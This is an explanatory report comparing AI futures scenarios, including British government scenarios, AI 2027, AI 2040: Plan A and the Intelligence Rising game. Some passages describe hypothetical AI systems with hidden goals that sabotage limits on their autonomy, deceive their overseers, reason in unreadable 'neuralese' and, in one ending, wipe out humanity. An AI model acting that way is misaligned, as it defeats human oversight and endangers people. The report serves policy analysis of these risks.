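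Take-Off has the largest benefits and the worst harms. AI systems automate AI research and, from 2029, outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Scientists make decades of progress in a few years, and economic growth returns to the rates of the post-war boom. But unemployment rises above recession levels, and the United States and China neglect safety in an arms race. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training. It controls critical services, sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and deceives the people who check it.

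### Stress-testing a policy

A stress test examines how a policy would perform in each of several scenarios. The Government Office for Science provides a blank grid for this, with a column for each scenario and four questions to answer about it. What makes the policy easier or harder to deliver? Has it succeeded by 2030, and why? Who gains and who loses? What would the government have to start, stop or change now for the policy to work?

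Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals from the AI-assisted attack traced earlier, and is considering two policies. It could require developers to vet the users of their most capable models and watch for attempts at hacking. Or it could pay hospitals to keep clinical systems on separate networks and practise restoring backups. A short version of the test might look like this:

| Scenario | Vetting and monitoring users | Separate networks and backups |
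|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Helps, but attackers can turn to open-weight models that are not far behind | Works against frequent attacks |
| Open Frontier | Fails, because attackers run downloaded models without safeguards | Works, and matters most here |
| Augmented Growth | Works well with the support of allied safety standards | Works, but staff who depend on AI cope badly when systems go down |
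| Transformation Economy | Easy to apply to two companies, but both are American and Britain has little leverage | Works, but is hard to fund as tax revenue falls |
| Take-Off | Stops some criminals but does nothing about the AI system's own hidden goals | Limits some damage, unless the AI system already runs the hospital's network |

The hospital measures are the more robust policy, because they do acceptably well in four scenarios and give some protection in the fifth. The test also suggests that the government should pay for them early, because in Transformation Economy they become hard to afford just as hospitals come to rely more on AI.

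It also suggests a signpost, the delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one. The Government Office for Science puts this delay at about three months now and imagines about 18 months in its Transformation Economy scenario. At the current delay, vetting the users of a new model keeps its abilities from attackers for only about three months. Hospitals may have time to fix the weaknesses the model can find, but only if they act quickly.

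A stress test is weak in one respect, which is that people fill in the grid by judgement. Another team might decide that vetting works better in Slow Burn, and the method can't show which team is right. A department testing its own policy also has a reason to rate it generously, so the test is more useful when outsiders fill in some of the cells.

### How one department used the scenarios

The Office reports that government departments have used the scenarios and regularly ask for them. It includes a detailed case study by staff at the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each to more extreme conditions further in the future. It also redefined the remaining uncertainties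 for health care. Adoption, for example, now included whether using AI would build Britain's own abilities or tie the health service to one supplier. The department then compared the effects on patients, staff and equality in each scenario, and revised the scenarios after interviewing clinicians, regulators, academics and others.

This is good evidence that a department can adapt a general set of scenarios to its own needs. But the case study covers the method and mentions no policy that the department changed as a result, so it does not show whether the exercise improved any decisions.

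The department's selection also had a drawback. By assuming high capability, it excluded Open Frontier, the only one of the five scenarios in which open-weight models compete with the best closed ones and attackers generally outpace defenders. Hospitals are obvious targets in that scenario. A department that wants to assume high capability could still combine Open Frontier's open access with more capable AI.

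### What the set leaves out

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios. But by keeping only three of them, the health department in effect gave the other two a probability of zero for that exercise.

The Office also assumes that the British government does not intervene with policy, so that departments can add a policy and see what difference it makes. This is sensible for a stress test, although the first report conceded that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. The assumption is also hard to maintain in a favourable scenario. In Augmented Growth, the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI, so the scenario seems to include British policy. A team testing a proposal for international standards in this scenario would start with much of the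 benefit already in place.

The Office also assumes that more capable AI will generally be adopted more widely, because reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. It admits that this could be wrong if access is limited or if laws and habits hold organisations back, in which case fewer people would also lose their jobs. None of the five scenarios combines a capability score above 1 with an adoption score below 4. The first set included one that did, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, partly because serious misuse made people nervous. In 2026 the Office merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is 4.

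The revision also removed a useful combination of high capability and high safety. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, while its replacement, Take-Off, scores 5 and 1. The Office says the new score reflects the scenario's themes more accurately, but departments now have no scenario in which AI progress takes off and the systems remain under control. They need one because even well-controlled AI of that ability could put millions out of work or give one country overwhelming power, and policies against misalignment would not help with either.

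### The lowest capability score and the mathematics of 2026

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both assume a capability score of 1. At that score, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself, and skilled people are still better at producing new insights. The Office lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields where this AI outperforms experts, and adds mathematics only at a score of 3.

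AI went beyond the lower description in mathematics within six months of the report's publication. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The proof builds on earlier human work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited that work. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

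AI can also complete longer tasks. At a score of 1, the Office expects AI in 2030 to do tasks that would take an experienced person days, in fields where the work can be checked. METR's November 2026 estimate of up to 27 hours is already more than three eight-hour working days. At a score of 3, the tasks could take a person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, which the time horizon would reach in nine or ten months at the recent doubling rate, or in about a year and a half at the older one. A score of 3 would probably come later than that, because the Office describes AI at this level as reliable enough for businesses to trust, and models with a 167-hour horizon would still fail half of the tasks that long.

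AI progress could still slow. People and computers can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to AI, and models have done worse at work that is harder to check, such as designing evaluations for METR. But the lowest score no longer describes the least capable AI that Britain could plausibly face in 2030. A department using Slow Burn today should assume that AI can already settle major mathematical questions, and ask what happens if that ability does not spread to fields where answers are hard to check.

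### The Centre for Future Generations' set

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also used morphological analysis to build a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, chosen to be as independent as possible. These make 512 combinations of answers, and rejecting a pair of answers rules out the 128 combinations that contain it.

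The Centre's answers have more precise definitions than the British scores. For example, the answer on automated AI research is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. The answer on an arms race is yes if the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to beat each other to a decisive advantage. These definitions make better signposts because people can more easily agree on whether a government has spent $10 billion than on whether the score for global cooperation has fallen from 3 to 2.

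One pair that the Centre rejected was an arms race without automated AI research. It reasoned that governments would probably not treat AI as such an urgent security matter unless AI was rapidly improving itself. But governments might race because they expect automated research soon, or fear that a rival will get it first. If so, the Centre ruled out a plausible future in which an arms race begins before AI research is automated.

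The Centre also checked groups of three answers, which can reveal contradictions that pairs do not. In one combination, one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and countries have not agreed to coordinate AI development. The Centre removed this combination because it assumed that the first two answers could both be true only with such an agreement.

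It also left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It did not think these unlikely, but it considered futures with misuse more relevant to policy. A reader who sees only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that powerful open-weight models always lead to large-scale misuse. Planners should therefore record which combinations they removed as contradictory and which they removed to keep the set small.

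The Centre's finished set has two main variables and five scenarios with ten endings, so a single scenario can branch, whereas each British scenario follows one course to 2030. The Centre made a binding international agreement on AI one of its nine questions, so its scenarios can include the kind of government action that the British set mostly leaves for departments to add. It left out job losses because it judged that they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Two of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, give a reason to question that, because they have equally capable AI but very different unemployment. The Centre's set is therefore more useful to a government deciding whether to seek a treaty, and the British set to one preparing for changes in work.

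## AI 2027 and AI 2040: a predicted path and a recommended path

The teams in London and Brussels each divided their attention among five futures, whereas the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, has twice put most of its effort into one. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a predictive scenario that describes, with dates, how AI companies might reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a normative scenario that describes how governments should handle the same technology, although it also contains predictions.

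### How the group wrote AI 2027

AI 2027 starts with the period up to mid-2025. Its writers worked out what would follow from that period, then what would follow next, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the governments and companies involved, and on comments from more than 100 people. They had no particular outcome in mind, and the first ending they reached, now called the "race" ending, was bleak. They then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that branches off from nearly the same events.

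The group said it aimed for predictive accuracy, and it cited an earlier success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He correctly predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step. He also got many things wrong, and one good scenario is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because many people write about the future of AI and some will be right by luck.

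### From coding agents to superintelligence

AI 2027 centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain trains a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses each to help build the next.

| Period | What happens in the story | What has to be true for it to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI agents start doing coding and research tasks, unreliably | More computing power and training keep making agents more capable |
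| Early 2026 | With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster | Companies use their best AI on AI research, and faster coding speeds up the research as a whole |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace | AI becomes good at choosing experiments as well as running them |
| During 2027 | AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything | A shortage of computing power for experiments does not cancel the gains, and skill at AI research carries over to other fields |
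| Later in 2027 | OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind | Training gives the AI the wrong goals, tests cannot settle whether it has them, and competition discourages a pause |

The "50% faster" figure covers only algorithmic progress, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which Agent-1 does not speed up. By that estimate, overall progress is only about 25% faster in early 2026. The feedback becomes powerful later, when each model speeds up work on the next by more than its predecessor did.

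A shortage of computing power is the most obvious thing that could stop this. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a thousand extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, gives part of the group's answer in his posts on *AI 2027*. The group had asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. The group reasoned that these modest gains would compound into a takeoff lasting about a year. The survey answers are weak evidence for such an important step in the argument, because the researchers were guessing about helpers they had never had.

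The two endings of AI 2027 depend on what OpenBrain does about its suspect AI. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and humanity dies out. In the slowdown ending, people stay in control, but very few of them hold the power. AI 2027 treats its forecast as less reliable after 2026. Up to then, it mostly extends existing trends. After that, AI's effect on AI research dominates, and AI 2027 says the 2027 events could plausibly run five times faster or slower than described.

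### Grading the predictions for 2025

Because AI 2027 includes dates and numbers, people can check its predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

To get this figure, the graders gave each of 15 predictions a multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. They combined the multipliers within categories such as computing power and revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Weighting all the predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected that approach because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than measures of what AI can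 do. Their reason is sensible, but the choice changes the result by 10 to 20 percentage points, so "65%" is a rough summary.

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
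| METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate | A central path from the group's model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

However, progress on time horizons was only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the group's original graph, which contained an error. The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to the plot but that nobody could measure well. Second Thoughts, a blog that examined the grading, put that score at 17%. One of the graders replied there that the score was low mostly because the group now thinks AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had believed when it wrote the story.

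The graders judged most of the story's qualitative predictions, such as impressive but unreliable agents, to be on pace, though they admit that some had already come true when the story was published. They also found the race between American companies closer than in the story, with a lead of zero to two months instead of three to nine.

The AI Futures Project then used the 65% figure to revise the takeoff dates. In the story, takeoff fills 2027, so it runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to July 2029. The AI Futures Project moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. The method is simple and easy to check, but it assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole story. Progress at 65% of the expected pace is weak evidence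 of whether a feedback loop will start once AI reaches the level the story predicts.

### Forecasts since then

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier outside review from 2025, was more favorable. It found progress only about a month behind the scenario by the end of September, though its author noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

The forecasting company FutureSearch helped with the original timeline forecast and was its most cautious contributor, expecting superhuman coders in 2032. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published in April, moved that date to 2031. FutureSearch was struck by how AI had learned to hack. In the story, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported the same of its Claude Mythos Preview model, which found thousands of serious software flaws, and restricted the model to about 40 organisations. Other parallels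 are looser. Officials in the story push individual "AI safety sympathizers" out of OpenBrain, whereas the real American government tried to blacklist Anthropic itself, and a judge blocked it. FutureSearch concedes that it can't count how many details of a story were right, and a reader looking for parallels will always find some. It also noted that the story was clearly wrong about China, which had played almost no visible part in reality.

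Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved later and then earlier again. He forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In January 2026, his median date for this was late 2029. By April, it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to 70–90% of the predicted pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may be due to their dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which actual progress had lagged badly. They also reported that a whole section, "China Wakes Up", had not come true. It predicted that by mid-2026 China's leaders would be merging the country's AI research into one national project.

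The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

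Critics of this update have disputed both the evidence and the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. He says that people who expect superintelligence to take longer mostly doubt the next step, mastering other fields, because AI may need data from the outside world to do that. He also thinks that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, which could explain much of the acceleration. He doubts the staff's own estimates too, calculating that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI's researchers, asked a similar question, typically said they would give up about 40% of staff, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

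These are good reasons to doubt the size of the speed-up, and the first applies to the whole story. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

The timeline model had problems from the start. It relied on METR's time horizons, a method that the group said in August plainly had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and small disagreements about how the trend will curve produce very different dates. Eli Lifland distrusted the original model enough to put his own median at 2030 when the model's output was December 2028. The group has since added two other methods,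 based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. Of the group's measures, the speed-up from AI was the furthest behind in February, but it was five months ahead in November. This swing suggests that the group still cannot measure the speed-up reliably, even if AI progress has accelerated.

### The whole story and its parts

The usual objection to predictive scenarios is that each added step makes the whole story less likely. This objection is especially strong for *AI 2027*. Ten steps that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all happening (0.8^10), and the scenario has many more than ten.

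Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He says the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but working out the details is useful even when a particular version is unlikely.

A stronger reply is that most of the steps do not matter to the conclusion. The story failed as a whole when China did not nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. But its writers' forecasts of takeoff moved closer that autumn, because American companies can automate AI research without Beijing's help. If only four of the ten steps are essential, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of reaching the same end is at least 41% (0.8^4), since other routes may lead there too. The objection therefore applies to anyone who believes the story in full, but much less to someone who believes that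 AI will automate AI research. But a reader can't easily tell which steps are essential. The group concedes that scenarios in general have this problem, since a novelist can hardly write that "with 38% probability" the government takes over the company. It used footnotes and expandable boxes to mark the uncertain parts. People may still find the story more likely because they can picture it, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments.

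Many readers also took 2027 for a firm date. It was the writers' single most likely year (the mode), while their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 70% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the group added a note explaining the difference to the opening of *AI 2027*, but a note can do little to correct the impression left by a date in the title. The group returned to 2027 a year later, but the early readers were still wrong to treat an uncertain forecast as a certain one.

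### Scenarios that influence what they describe

A widely read scenario can also change the future it describes. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. A politician could conclude from it that superintelligence is too dangerous to rush, or that America's lead over China is only two months and losing it would be fatal. RAND's early nuclear scenarios carried a similar risk because they focused on surprise attacks.

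The group answers that *AI 2027* is not a recommendation. It also wrote an ending in which OpenBrain slows down, and offered prizes for the best competing scenarios. But it clearly hoped to influence people. Alexander wants researchers who consider letting AI reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, to remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story. A story that can discourage a decision can also encourage one, so *AI 2027* could encourage choices that the group doesn't recommend. Vance's interest shows that the story reached people in government, but it doesn't show what he concluded from it.

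This influence also makes the scenario harder to grade. If governments stop the race because they read the race ending, the prediction will be wrong even though the scenario was useful as a warning. The group now partly addresses this by forecasting what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. These forecasts are clearer, but nobody will be able to score them fairly if governments intervene.

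### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a theory of victory, to use Convergence Analysis's term. The project believes that if AI companies keep racing, either people will lose control of superintelligent AI or a tiny group will control it and, through it, everyone else. It wants governments to prevent both outcomes by delaying superintelligence and spreading power. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

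The two countries make their deal in 2029. *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the plan, gives the order of events:

1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure.
2. The whole world temporarily stops training new models, while people go on using existing ones.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Every leading company must publish its algorithms and give others access to its models.

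Dozens of companies in many countries can then catch up with the leaders, and outside researchers can see what each is doing. Regulators hold back improvements in algorithms, so most progress comes from adding computing power, which is easier to see and control. To keep the deal in force, the United States and China each retain the ability to destroy the other's AI data centres, though a country that did so would lose its own. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

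People get many of AI's benefits before superintelligence arrives. In the group's economic model, average real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, and an American "Citizen's Dividend" supports people who lose their jobs. Once researchers are confident that AI systems are fully aligned, people hand control to them. Many readers would find this handover more alarming than the delay is reassuring, because it would be hard to reverse.

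The writers stress that Plan A is a recommendation and not their best guess about the future, but they do predict what would follow if governments adopted it. These are conditional forecasts of the kind Sarma and colleagues asked for, although people can score them only if governments try something like the plan.

### Scenario scrutiny

The writers chose a story partly as a test. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) defines scenario scrutiny as trying to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better. A stress test takes one policy through several existing futures, whereas scenario scrutiny requires the writer to build a future around the policy, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests.

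Some proposals, such as a call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI, turn out to have no content when someone has to write down who does what. Others don't address the main problem. A law making developers liable for the harm their AI causes might prevent some risky products, but in *AI 2027* it would not help OpenBrain decide whether to shut down Agent-4 while a rival is two months behind.

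The method changed Plan A. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had superhuman coders. They then realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and moved this work up their list of real-world priorities.

The same questions apply to the first step of the plan, in which each country declares its computing infrastructure. Each government has a reason to hide some chips, because it could continue a secret project while everyone else stopped. Inspectors therefore have to compare the declarations with records of how many chips exist. Suppose there are 10 million advanced chips, and a secret project would need 150,000 of them to be dangerous (both figures are invented). If the inspectors can trace 98%, 200,000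 are still missing, which is enough for such a project. They would have to trace more than 98.5%, including chips that smugglers and resellers moved years earlier. Chipmakers would therefore have to start registering sales well before the deal in 2029, and a government could require this now, without waiting for China.

The story still lacks a rule for handling missing chips. If the inspectors cannot find 150,000 Chinese chips and Chinese officials say the chips wore out, the rule would have to settle who decides whether to believe the officials, by what date, and what the United States may do if it doesn't believe them. Without such a rule, the deal could collapse over an honest mistake or continue despite cheating.

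Passing the test is little evidence on its own that a plan will work. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should demand but which is not enough reason to hire the builder. Writers can also become more confident in a plan merely because they have described it in detail, and a plan that works in one scenario may fail in others. Scenario scrutiny is therefore best used before a stress test, to find out whether a plan can work at all.

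### Objections to Plan A

The most contested part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is publishing all AI research. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that anyone could run a superintelligent AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. This reader wanted governments to restrict AI knowledge, much as they restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to it if the political will appeared. Another participant warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without telling the other.

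The plan's supporters also hoped that transparency would slow research down, since a company gains less from a discovery that it has to share. But researchers like to publish, and companies still benefit from being first. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's writers, conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

That makes the quality of the regulators crucial. A second LessWrong reader tested it with a short scenario in which an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they have spoken to their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The reader doubted that regulators could slow progress in algorithms more than twofold. In the story, the deal has to stretch the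 one year of progress between 2029 and 2030 over 11 years, so a twofold slowdown would fall far short unless the pause and the limits on computing power provided most of the delay.

The same reader would prefer to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, which would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Kokotajlo thought this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much greater advantage if few other chips existed. The reader answered that spies would probably discover such a project and that the chips would wear out in about five years.

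The research group Forethought raises another objection involving chips in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the deal broke down after years of building data centres, companies would have far more computing power than they have today, so the race would restart much faster. How much this matters depends on the risk of extinction without a deal. A faster race can hardly make things worse if that risk is already 99%, but if it is 10%, the plan could turn a manageable danger into a severe one. The plan's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would eliminate the chips if the deal collapsed. For that to work, each government has to believe that the other would destroy the data centres its own economy had come to depend on.

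It also requires agreement on what counts as a breach. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes in detail how governments would watch and threaten each other, but barely describes how they would make decisions together. The case of the missing chips supports this criticism. Of the criticisms of the plan, this seems the most important to answer, because a deal that lasts a decade will face many such disputes.

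Others doubt the story's politics. A reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues observed that the story requires American leaders to accept by about 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that it is inseparable from relations with China. He also asked why no government in the story takes over the AI companies, which might be more popular than a treaty. Events offer some support for both sides. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. But guardrails fall far short of a pause, and jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found that China's record of the meeting added little detail.

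Lifland and colleagues now think the schedule in their own plan is too slow. A deal in 2029 made sense if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They call for the whole industry to pause first and for an international agreement to follow. The same reasoning can support the plan's main measures on a different timetable, but the scenario no longer shows that there is time to prepare the inspections.

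### Other plans and other good futures

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. This coalition would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research instead of publishing it, but people could still use today's safe applications. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. This avoids the dangers of open research and a growing stock of chips, but people would wait longer for new medicines and for the wealth that Plan A is meant to bring in the 2030s.

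Other hopeful scenarios do not depend on a treaty. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes futures that people might want to aim for. In "A bright winter", one of the endings in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI runs into technical limits, so developers turn to smaller, cheaper models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities. By 2029, AI is less spectacular but more widely useful and trusted. A government can encourage small local models but can't make AI hit a technical limit, so this scenario is more useful for showing what a good outcome might look like than how to reach it.

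The day after the launch, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asked others to write scenarios for their own proposals, because nobody had worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth. Until someone does, comparisons will be uneven, because Plan A includes enough detail about inspectors, chips and dates for readers to find flaws that would stay hidden in a two-page proposal.

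## Intelligence Rising and other tabletop exercises

Someone who writes a scenario alone has to decide what every government and company in it would do. In a tabletop exercise, different people play those decision-makers, and each pursues their own side's goals. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research suggesting that this might help people predict decisions. Both experts and novices did very badly at predicting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the conflict predicted the real decisions much more accurately.

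Those researchers could compare their results with what had happened. Nobody can do that yet for a race to build AGI, though such a race meets the conditions under which Avin and colleagues recommend role play: the outcome depends on how several parties react to one another, their options are unclear, and they expect large changes. The most thoroughly documented game about such a race is Intelligence Rising, which three of its designers have described in detail.

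### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried a first version in July 2017, though the designers date Intelligence Rising itself to 2018. Players chose their own roles and could take any action, and a facilitator decided what happened. Each game lasted four to eight turns, with each turn covering a year or two. In one game, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 their world had 17.1% unemployment, a basic income that kept most people content, and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars. AGI existed, and sources put their confidence in its safety at anywhere from 25% to 75%. The games varied so much that it was hard to find patterns, so in 2019 the designers wrote firmer rules.

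Under these rules there are four teams: the American and Chinese governments, and one technology company from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn covers two years and runs as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a recruitment drive to a naval blockade.
3. Each team divides its research capacity among AI projects.
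4. The facilitator works out the results of all the teams' choices at once. Teams can keep their actions and research secret from the others.

Research follows a four-level "technology tree", in which teams must complete earlier technologies before starting later ones. One branch covers AI that models language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. New products create "concerns", such as disinformation or job losses, which reduce global stability unless a team deals with them. To decide whether a policy action works, the facilitator considers the team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and often rolls dice. For instance, a team playing the US government that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass an extra check that represents opposition in Congress.

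A typical game ends when a team deploys "radically transformative AI", the top level of the tree, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy on the same turn, each rolls separately, and everyone gets a bad ending if any system is unsafe. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one system, 64% with two, and 51% with three. A few games end earlier because one side gains a decisive advantage in cyber power.

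### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Futures*, 2025) analysed 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The data are mostly the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the study. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the games. Each facilitator reread their own forms and listed the patterns they had noticed. A fourth author, who had not run any games, then led a session to group these patterns.

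The facilitators agreed on 12 recurring patterns. When research was public, the technology companies almost always raced. They spent much of their time telling governments that safety was important, while neglecting it themselves until the last turns. Several teams often reached the top of the technology tree together. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams that had spent the game getting ahead could lose their lead in a single turn.

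No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams paused earlier, before anyone had reached the top level, and those games often went better. Teams seem to have found it much easier to agree on a pause while that level was still some way off.

Cooperation was rare and usually came from governments, through nationalisation or partnerships with companies. Games were most likely to end well when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns, and agreed on a treaty with strict verification. It also helped if each side promised to leave the other's system of government alone, because a state that expected to lose its independence had a strong reason to attack first. Treaties drafted in a hurry near the end usually failed. The exercises left the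 facilitators more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese lead if an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy.

### The world, the players and the rules

Some of these patterns may reflect how real governments and companies behave, but the game's rules or its players could also explain each one.

| Pattern | What in the game could have produced it |
|---|---|
| Companies race and leave safety until late | Teams have formal victory conditions, and the game has a last turn |
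| Governments react too slowly | The designers let companies outpace any government that does not act early |
| Cyberattacks often decide the ending | Cyber power is one of only three kinds of power that teams can build up |
| Some parties break their treaties | Facilitators could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to defect |
| China is more consistent on safety than the United States | Only the American team faces elections, and most players came from Europe or the United States |
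| A change from a Democratic to a Republican president ends badly | American players found it hard to switch between playing the two parties |

The finding about governments is the least informative about the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead of passive governments, and governments did fall behind. The finding about China is also weak, because it comes mainly from Westerners' ideas of how Chinese leaders behave, and the facilitators doubted that players who portrayed a role confidently did so accurately.

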